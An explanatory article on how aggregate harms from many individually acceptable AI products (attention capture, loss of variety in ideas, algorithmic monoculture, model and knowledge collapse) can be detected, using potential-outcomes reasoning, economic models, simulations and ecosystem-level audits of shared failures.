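# How to detect harms that arise only from many individually acceptable AI products

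## What aggregate harms are and why testing products one at a time can miss them

An aggregate harm appears only across many AI products or many users, even though each product passes its own test. These products include social media ranking systems, chatbots, writing assistants, and the systems employers and lenders use to score applicants. Developers mostly test each product separately, by checking its outputs for errors and dangerous content or by comparing people who have it with people who don't. A developer can do all of this well and still not know how much of a person's day goes to all the apps on their phone combined, or how many applicants are rejected by every employer in a city.

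Suppose a company changes the ranking of its video feed. In its trial, people with the new ranking watch 8 minutes more a day than people with the old one, like it a little better, and see no more prohibited content. The company allows a change to add at most 15 minutes, so the new ranking passes. Nine other companies with apps on the same phones run the same trial and get the same result. No one has looked at the whole day of a person who uses all ten apps. The worry is attention capture, design that draws more time or attention from people than they would choose to give on reflection.

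A writing assistant can also pass its tests. Suppose graders compare essays that students wrote with and without the assistant and give the assisted essays higher marks. None of the assisted essays contains anything false or offensive. But if the assistant suggests the same opening argument and the same two examples to every student, a teacher who reads all thirty essays will find fewer ideas than she did the year before. This would be a small case of epistemic homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas, arguments, styles or sources across a population. Graders can't detect it by scoring the essays one at a time.

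Both cases are invented. Finding out whether real products behave like this is hard, partly because aggregate harm can arise in several ways that require different evidence.

### Five routes to an aggregate harm

Small effects can add up, over weeks for one person or across products and people. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, borrow a comparison to refinery pollution from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Each release of waste may do little harm even if the total does a great deal, and a neighbour who develops asthma may be unable to link it to the pollution. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, describes a similar pattern inside a single product. Safety evaluators score a chatbot's replies one at a time, so they can miss a child becoming emotionally dependent over weeks of conversation in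 which no reply breaks a policy.

Small effects also require large trials to detect. A common rule of thumb for a two-group trial is that each group needs 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If daily phone time varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, detecting an effect of 8 minutes takes 900 people per group, and detecting an effect of one minute takes 57,600. A large platform can run the larger trial, but most outside researchers cannot, and a smaller trial that finds "no significant effect" does not rule out a one-minute effect. The length of a trial matters too. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares short, single-task experiments with AI to a diet study that looks at one meal, which is useful for learning about mechanisms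 but doesn't show the effects of years of eating.

Harm can also come from spillovers, which are effects of one person's use on other people, including non-users. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure to AI, which people choose, from ambient exposure, which reaches them whether or not they choose it. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still wait in an emergency department where an algorithm sets the order of the queue, and one person's activity on a platform can change what their friends see there. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) extends the point to relationships, where a system that shapes how its user treats other people can hurt someone who never uses it. A trial that enrols only users leaves these people out, and one that compares users with non-users can make harm to non-users look like a benefit to users. For example, if students with an AI assistant raise the grading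 curve, students without one get lower marks, and the researcher records the wider gap as a larger benefit.

Many systems may make mistakes about the same people. If three lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten, and their errors are independent, one creditworthy applicant in a thousand can't get a loan from any of them. If all three buy the same scoring system, that rises to one in ten. An auditor who checks each lender separately finds a 10% error rate in both cases. Monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems built from shared parts. The shared part may be only a common habit in collecting data. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that detect melanoma, which are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients dominate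 the training data. A darker-skinned patient who seeks a second opinion from another such model may therefore meet the same weakness.

Feedback is harder to test because the product keeps changing. A video feed adjusts to what people watch, which depends in turn on what it has shown them. Video makers may also produce more of whatever the ranking favours and post some of it on rival apps. A trial before release captures only the start of this loop, when the product has not yet changed users' habits. Parikh and colleagues add that developers update their models between observations, so a researcher who follows people for a year may be studying several products under one name.

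The last route, loss of variety, differs from the others in that the harm cannot exist in a single output. One can measure the variety of a set of texts as the average dissimilarity between all pairs of texts in it. A single text forms no pairs, so the measure is undefined for it, and an evaluator who scores outputs one at a time cannot detect a decline. Variety can also fall without any output failing, since thirty essays can all be good and still be alike.

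### Direct effect and total effect

Spillovers make it necessary to say exactly which effect a study estimates, and the notation of potential outcomes makes this possible. Let *z* equal 1 if a person uses the product and 0 if not, and let *p* be the share of everyone else who uses it. Then *Y*(*z*, *p*) is the outcome that the person would have under that combination, for instance a score on a wellbeing scale. Only one combination ever comes about for a given person at a given time. The rest are "potential", and a researcher can at best estimate their averages across people. (Reducing everyone else to a share is a simplification, since a friend's use probably matters more than a stranger's.)

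The direct effect is the difference a product makes to one user while everyone else's use stays the same:

direct effect at *p* = average of *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*)

The total effect is the difference between a population in which everyone uses the product and one in which nobody does:

total effect = average of *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

Adding and subtracting *Y*(0, 1) shows how the two are related:

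total effect = [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)] + [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)], averaged over people

The first bracket is the direct effect when everyone else uses the product. The second is the spillover onto a person who abstains while everyone else uses it. An ordinary trial treats the second bracket as zero. This relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which holds that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that the treatment comes in a single version. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both parts, because people share algorithmic environments and because a chatbot adapts to each person, which makes "daily use" a different treatment for every user.

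Suppose that using a product benefits each user by 2, and that its spread harms everyone, users included, by 3 times the share of people who use it, so *Y*(*z*, *p*) = 2*z* − 3*p*.

| Share using | A user's outcome | A non-user's outcome | User minus non-user | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a first user appears) | +2.0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 10% | +1.7 | −0.3 | +2 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
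| 100% (a lone person abstains) | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2 | −1.0 |

A researcher who compares users with non-users finds a difference of +2, whatever share of people use the product. Even a large, randomised, error-free trial would give this result, because the harm falls equally on both groups and cancels out of the difference. Yet universal use leaves everyone at −1, compared with 0 if nobody used the product. Until two thirds of people use it, each user is still better off than before the product existed, so early complaints would come from non-users. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because a person who quits at full adoption drops from −1 to −3.

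Whether the total effect is positive or negative depends on the numbers. If the cost had been 1 times the share, the effect of universal use would have been +1, and some products have spillovers that help other people. A difference of +2 between users and non-users is compatible with all of these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary *p* itself, for example by giving the product to every pupil in some schools and to none in others.

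### Why the effects of separate products do not simply add

Adding up the results of separate product tests can give the wrong total, even when each test is done well. Each of the ten video apps adds 8 minutes a day in its own trial. If none of that time comes out of the other nine, a person with all ten apps spends 80 more minutes a day on them. But some of the extra time on one app will be time the person would otherwise have spent on another. If 60% of each gain comes from the other nine, the net addition is 40% of 80, or 32 minutes.

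Either total exceeds a 15-minute limit that every app meets on its own, and displacement would have to exceed about 81% for the ten apps together to stay within it. The total could also be more than 80 minutes if a notification from one app leads people to open several others. We can't tell from the single-app trials which total is right unless the experimenters also recorded what people did with the rest of the day.

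In principle, a researcher could settle this with a simple experiment that gives one group all ten changes and another group none, then measures the whole day. (Learning what each app contributes under every combination of the other nine would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups.) But each company can switch only its own app, so none can run the experiment alone. Even a correct total in minutes would not measure total harm, because harm need not rise in proportion to use. For example, the first 8 minutes might replace television, while the last 8 might replace sleep. Parikh and colleagues expect some effects of AI to be beneficial at moderate levels and harmful at extremes.

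### How much evaluation reaches the level of society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out the standard framework for this problem. It divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context. Evaluators test the system and its parts at the capability layer, study the people who use it at the human interaction layer, and study its effect on the surrounding society, economy or natural environment at the systemic impact layer. For misinformation, they would examine how often the system produces false statements at the first layer, whether people who read those statements come to believe them at the second, and how public knowledge and trust in shared media change at the third. The layers have no sharp boundaries, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

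Their account of the third layer explicitly includes two of the five routes: effects too small to detect in individual interactions, and growing sameness in knowledge and creative work. They take the underlying idea from safety engineering, where specialists once certified a plant by checking each component but later found that this fails for complex systems. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) rely on the same tradition in noting that harm can emerge from interactions even when every component works as intended.

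Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they could find up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 200 evaluations up to mid-December 2023 and found the same imbalance. These counts predate most of the products people use today, and the 5.3% covers every kind of systemic impact, including energy use and jobs.

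Later reviews sort the field differently. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found six traditions of evaluation, one of which concerns real-world impact. The consultancy Nous Group reports in *What we talk about when we talk about AI evaluation* that 57% of those papers dealt with benchmarking and 3% with real-world impact. The 3% is weak evidence about the whole field, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for diversity and left out studies of how people react to AI. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics, using a literature search that ended in February 2024. They found that 57.3% of the measures assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (one measure can count more than once).

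For 2026, there are statements by people who work in the field but no new count using the old categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the risks that arise when many AI systems and people interact under system safety, and describes audits of system and organisational safety as uncommon. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), published in October, still describes capability benchmarks as the dominant standard. The imbalance has therefore very likely lasted, though nobody can say whether the share at the third layer is now nearer 3% or 10%. Some official evaluators have begun to measure whole populations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but this figure doesn't show how that use affects them.

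Part of the explanation is that no one in particular is responsible for the third layer, testing systemic impact. Weidinger and Isaac assign capability testing mainly to model developers, interaction testing to the companies that build applications, and systemic impact to outside parties such as governments, who usually lack the data. Developers have little reason to do this testing themselves. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at AI developers, and one said that social impact evaluations often run only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or meet a regulator's demand. Raman and colleagues find that AI policies tend to target acute risks visible in a single model or system. One exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", though it gives the term its own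 legal meaning. Scholars such as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh have proposed a framework for the wider problem.

### What a claim of aggregate harm must supply

Before anyone can test the statement "AI is making us all think alike", it needs an outcome, a population, a comparison, and a judgement that the change is bad.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that supplies most of these. It would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression and look for a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The researchers would track chatbot use for 12 months through self-reports and app logs, and compare different levels of use. They foresee several difficulties: adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots, time with a chatbot displaces other activities, and the chatbot itself changes during the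 year. The study is also limited to estimating something close to a direct effect, because all the adolescents live in the same society, with the same share of chatbot users around them. To learn whether a generation with chatbots is more depressed than it would have been without them, researchers would need to estimate the total effect, which requires a different comparison.

The choice of population matters just as much. Company logs cover only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In the national survey they analyse, 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, so logs of personal use would miss the other 43%, along with most of the effects that other people's use has on them.

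The judgement is the part that researchers most often leave unstated. Weidinger and colleagues observe that every evaluation ends by comparing a result with some standard of what is good, fair or safe enough. People often dispute that standard for aggregate harms, though few dispute it for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. Spelling checkers make texts more alike and hardly anyone minds, so researchers who call a measured fall in variety a harm need to argue what kind of variety is worth keeping, and for whom. Similarly, thirty-two more minutes a day on video apps count as attention capture only if people would not, on reflection, choose to spend them that way, and usage logs don't record whether they would.

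## What mathematical models and simulations predict

A mathematical model can show that an aggregate harm is possible even when everybody involved acts sensibly, and it can identify the conditions that produce the harm, but it cannot show that the harm has happened. Evaluators can use those conditions to decide what to measure. For example, if a model produces harm only when recruiters make unrelated mistakes, evaluators should check whether real recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. A modeller can also calculate a product's total effect directly by running the same simulated population with and without the product.

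### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Most worries about monoculture in hiring are that employers who all rely on one algorithm will fail together after a shock, much as a single pathogen can destroy a field planted with one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether monoculture could do harm without a shock.

In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm either ranks the candidates with its own evaluator or uses an algorithmic ranking from a vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators work independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

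In a small example of what can go wrong, with invented numbers, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0. A ranking either gets the order right or puts the best candidate last (2, 0, 10). The firms' private rankings are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, while a shared ranking is wrong 30% of the time. If at least one firm has a correct ranking, they hire the candidates worth 10 and 2, for a total of 12. If both have a wrong one, they miss the best candidate and their hires are worth only 2 in total.

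| Rankings in use | Chance that both firms miss the best candidate | Average total | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 50% × 50% = 25% | 9.5 | 4.75 each |
| One private, one shared | 50% × 30% = 15% | 10.5 | 4.45 private, 6.05 shared |
| Both shared | 30% | 9.0 | 4.50 each |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking whatever its rival does. It gets 6.05 instead of 4.75 if the rival uses a private ranking, and 4.50 instead of 4.45 if the rival uses the shared one. Both firms therefore use it, and each gets 4.50 instead of the 4.75 it would get without the vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has reason to take it.

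The harm appears only if the algorithm is better than the evaluators but not too much better. With these candidates, if the shared ranking is wrong between 31% and 50% of the time, only one of the firms benefits from using it, and the total rises. Just below 31%, the other firm switches too, and the total drops from about 10.5 to 8.9. Below 25%, the firms do better with the shared ranking than they did with two private ones.

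Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range exists, however accurate the private rankings are, if two conditions hold. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π places first and second. One condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The first condition is that a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when an equally accurate ranking puts a different candidate first. A firm that hires after its rival then benefits from using an independent ranking. The second condition is that this firm does better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in the small case.

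They also hold for any set of candidates under the Mallows model, a standard way of generating noisy rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard, sharing has no effect of its own, and firms should use the most accurate ranking. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. Total value falls by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551 in an example with three firms and four candidates. They also construct cases in which total value becomes negative, which can happen when a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces.

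*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when no firm wants to switch rankings, the firms' hires are worth at least half as much as they would be under the best possible choice of rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The result holds for any number of firms and rankings. The proof starts from the candidates whom firms would hire under the best choice. If earlier firms have already hired candidates who make up at least half of that group's value, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, firms could get at least half of the value by switching rankings, and since none wants to switch, their current hires must be worth at least as much.

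This guarantee holds only if no candidate has a negative value and each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the rankings are badly biased, the loss has no limit. The guarantee covers only the total value of hires, so it doesn't protect people whom every firm rejects. In the small case, the best candidate gets no job 30% of the time when the firms share a ranking and 25% when they don't, even though the shared ranking makes fewer mistakes.

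The result depends on private rankings being independent, and neither paper checks this against hiring data. Recruiters who rely on the same test scores, or have the same prejudices, will make some of the same mistakes. In the small case, a correlation of 0.2 between the private rankings' errors raises the chance that both miss the best candidate from 25% to 30%, which removes the harm from sharing. Auditors can run real algorithms on the same applicants to measure how much their errors overlap. To judge whether an algorithm made things worse, they would also need to know how much errors overlapped among the recruiters it replaced.

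### Apps that compete for the same hours

Anderson and de Palma (2012), in *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, modelled advertisers who compete for people's limited attention. They found that there was too much advertising overall, although it was divided optimally among industries. An advertiser who sends one more message gains from being noticed, but other advertisers bear the loss when it crowds out their messages.

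Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, studied a similar problem among apps that earn money from users' time. In their model, each company chooses how addictive to make its app. A more addictive app gives the user less value for the same amount of time, but makes an extra minute more tempting. The user sees how addictive each app is, decides which to join, and then divides her time among them.

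In one version, *a* minutes on an app with addictiveness *d* give a benefit of *v*(*a* − *d*), where each extra minute adds less than the one before. If *d* is 20, an hour on the app is worth only what 40 minutes would otherwise be worth. A user with *A* minutes for two apps gets the most from them when the next minute is worth the same on both, which means that *a*₁ − *d*₁ = *a*₂ − *d*₂. The first app's time is therefore

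*a*₁ = *A*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

When neither app has addictive features, a user with two hours to spend gives each app 60 minutes. If the first app adds such features, raising its *d* to 20, it gets 70 minutes and its rival gets 50. If the rival also raises its *d* to 20, each app gets 60 minutes again and earns what it did at the start, but the user gets less value from her two hours.

The contest stops when she is about to give up one of the apps. If *v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/120), this happens when *d* reaches about 20 minutes, and by then her total benefit has fallen from 0.79 to 0.56. With only one app, her benefit would have been 0.63, because there would have been no rival to take time from and so no reason to make the app addictive.

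Competition makes users worse off in this way when their time is scarce. When they have plenty of it, a single company can use addictive features to draw more time in total, and a rival restrains it by giving users an alternative. Ichihashi and Kim also find that if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, all the companies would earn more under a common cap on addictiveness, but a company that adopted the cap alone would lose users' time to the others.

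All this assumes that companies gain attention by making their apps worse. If a feature makes an app both better and harder to put down, competition to add it improves quality. Ichihashi and Kim cite evidence that app use can be habit-forming, but they do not estimate the addictiveness of any real app. An evaluator could not estimate it from total screen time, which stays at two hours throughout the example, and would need to find out how much users value that time.

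### Systems that learn from their own influence

Researchers have also simulated recommenders' feedback loops. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) does this for several types of recommender. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, describes the 2017 study's procedure. At each step, every simulated user sees a list of the items that the recommender rates as best for them. The user has only a rough idea of how good each item is, and picks one based on that and the item's place in the list. The researchers either train the recommender once or retrain it repeatedly on choices that its earlier lists have influenced.

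The baseline for comparison was a world in which every user gets the recommendations that best match their true preferences. This is a better baseline than complete variety, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The feedback made users' behaviour more alike than in that world, without a corresponding increase in benefit to them.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the recommender treats each choice as evidence of taste, even if the user picked an item because it was at the top of the list. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown. The finding still matters for product testing, because a company that tries out a new algorithm on its old logs is partly measuring the influence of the old algorithm. Showing a small random group of users an unranked list would give the company data less affected by the old algorithm.

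Generative AI has its own feedback loop, because models train on text from the web and other models now write some of that text. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published further results in 2024. Peterson (2024) recounts in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that they distinguish an early stage, in which rare material disappears, from a late stage, in which the output narrows to something unlike the original data. In one experiment, Shumailov's team gave a small language model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

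Random sampling alone can start this process. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample that leaves the fact out cannot learn it, and neither can a model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov's result depends on replacing the human data with model output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each generation's output to the original data, and the collapse no longer occurred. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes research on another remedy, adding new human data at each step. These experiments use real models, so they test the mechanism more directly than a pure simulation does. However, the outcome on the web depends on which data developers keep and how fast people write new text.

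Model output can do harm even when the old data is kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on the growing mixture ended up worse than one trained on human data alone. Old data also lacks anything people have learned since it was collected. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that cheap AI text could soon make up a larger share of the text in languages where people have published little online, so models in those languages would degrade sooner. Researchers could check this conjecture by estimating the share of AI text in each language.

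### Knowledge collapse

Peterson modelled what happens to human knowledge when people can choose between easy AI answers and slower ways of learning. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn in a traditional way, ask an AI, or learn nothing. Traditional learning draws a sample from the whole curve, while asking an AI takes less effort but draws only from the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People are rewarded more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth, so rare ideas become more rewarding when others neglect them. People discover this only gradually, from the rewards of earlier rounds.

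In the default version, the AI covers ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge to be all there is. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI costs as much as traditional learning, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is half the price. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times as large.)

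The predicted narrowing of public knowledge depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the AI leaves out a lot. Its limit of 0.75 standard deviations excludes about 45% of a normal distribution. When Peterson widens the limit to two standard deviations, which excludes less than 5%, the effect is minimal. The second assumption is that new generations mistake the knowledge they inherit for the whole. Without it, public knowledge loses some of its tails but does not keep narrowing.

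There is some evidence that AI answers neglect rare material. When Peterson repeatedly asked two small language models to list languages, they named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a newer study in which AI search engines returned significantly fewer little-known sources. Neither result shows that people who rely on AI end up knowing less as a group. Counting AI-written pages would not show this either, because people can spread a model's choices in text they write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them unaided. A detector of AI text would not flag that article.

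Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar worry from a different direction. In their model the AI's answers are not too narrow, but people have less reason to learn. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. By working on their own cases, people learn about both, and they add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI that gives good advice on each case reduces the reward for this work, and people have no private reason to keep adding to the shared stock. The stock changes over time according to

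1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ) + *Σ*²

where *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *E* is everyone's total effort, *λ* is what a unit of effort adds, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When *X* is very small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to *X*², while people choose effort proportional to *X* to the power *ε*/2. If *ε* is greater than 4, the chosen effort shrinks faster than the required effort, and a small stock of knowledge falls to zero. A society that starts with enough knowledge can keep it only if the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, knowledge collapses from any starting point. If *ε* is less than 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock but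 doesn't create a self-sustaining collapse.

At an elasticity of 4, which is large, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to respond less where institutions require a minimum, as medical training does. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the Acemoglu paper never estimates how strongly effort responds, even though its conclusion depends on this. They also criticise its assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge. That assumption fits poorly with AI's role in protein design, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention. In an extension of the Acemoglu model, AI generates some general knowledge. The same forces operate as long as this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human effort, but the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero.

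The closest evidence so far comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning less, or doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. They may also be spending the time they save on other work that adds to public knowledge. Researchers would have to track what programmers do outside the site to tell these possibilities apart.

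In other models, people's ability to notice that something is wrong matters more. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, an older result in which being able to copy others easily does not make a population better off on average. The paradox remains when an AI that learns from the population's average is added, but disappears if people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. Similarly, public knowledge in Peterson's model stays closer to the truth when people are quicker to update their estimates of the value of what they are missing.

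*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) likewise finds tipping points when people rely too heavily on AI answers, and that stricter checks on what enters public archives prevent most of the collapses. It estimates that the contribution of a unit of human skill to those archives fell from 0.70 before ChatGPT to 0.22 afterwards, but this does not show that a tipping point is near. A more direct test would be to give people AI answers with known errors and omissions, and count how many people notice and consult another source.

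## Audits that compare many AI systems on the same cases

Auditors can find out how much the mistakes of real systems overlap by giving all the systems the same cases. This is an ecosystem-level audit, which examines the set of systems that the same people encounter.

Auditors record the results in a failure matrix, with a row for each person or case and a column for each system. A cell contains 1 if the system failed on that case, for instance by rejecting a qualified applicant, and 0 if it succeeded. A standard evaluation averages each column to get that system's error rate. An ecosystem-level audit also examines each row. In this invented example, three employers screen the same five qualified applicants, and each employer wrongly rejects one of them.

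| Applicant | Shared mistakes: A | B | C | Separate mistakes: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ema | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every employer has a 20% error rate in both halves of the table. Ana gets no interviews when the employers' mistakes are shared, but everyone gets interviews from at least two employers when the mistakes are separate. The three 1s in Ana's row show a systemic failure, in which every system rejects or misjudges the same person or case.

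### Measuring shared failure

Inaccurate systems will sometimes fail the same person by chance. To allow for this, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divided the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on for all *k* systems. A value of 1 means that systemic failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, all three will fail on 0.1% of cases, or 1,000 people in a million. If an auditor finds that all three fail on 4% of cases, or 40,000 people in a million, the ratio is 40.

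The ratio's maximum depends on how accurate the systems are. If three systems each fail on 10% of cases, they can all fail together on at most 10% of cases, so the ratio can't exceed 100. If each fails on half of all cases, the maximum is 4. The ratio can therefore be low even when systemic failures are common, so auditors need to report the rate of those failures as well.

Bommasani and Creel's team used the measure to test whether shared components cause shared failures. They trained models for several prediction tasks on credit and census data, using either the same people's records for every task or different people's records from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different people's records. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.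 In tests on photographs of faces, models built from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from the same foundation model. An auditor therefore can't use a list of systems' suppliers to work out how much their failures overlap.

### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the failure matrix to commercial services. They used eleven datasets from HAPI, a collection of about 1.7 million data points that another team had gathered by testing such services between 2020 and 2022. The eleven datasets contained about 522,000 cases. The tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, recognise a spoken command, or name the emotion on a face. Three services attempted each task, and the providers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

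In all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The rate of systemic failure ranged from 0.2% to 18.1% and was often about half the error rate of the most accurate service, so when that service failed on a case, there was often only about an even chance that at least one of the others got it right. The table shows five of the datasets, with expected rates calculated by multiplying the three services' error rates.

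| Dataset | Best service's error rate | All three fail: expected | All three fail: observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (facial emotion) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

FLUENT has by far the highest ratio because its services were so accurate that all three would hardly ever fail by chance. Systemic failures were 18 times as common in EXPW as in FLUENT.

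Improving one service did little to reduce the number of cases that all of them failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the cases the service originally got wrong, but on only 10% of the cases it fixed. When Amazon's service improved on the WAIMAI reviews, it corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones. Amazon could truthfully have reported better accuracy, even though all three services still failed on the same number of reviews.

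For results by race, the team used a separate set of 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had confirmed as malignant or benign, and compared two diagnostic models with two dermatologists. On the darkest skin tones, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. On the lightest, they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin tone, but exceeded the independent rate by more than the models' did. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because each group had so few images, but the comparison does show that doctors can also fail on the same cases more often than chance predicts.

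### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The services in HAPI are now several generations old. For language models, the main study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

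Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern persists, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but a second model will be less useful for catching them.

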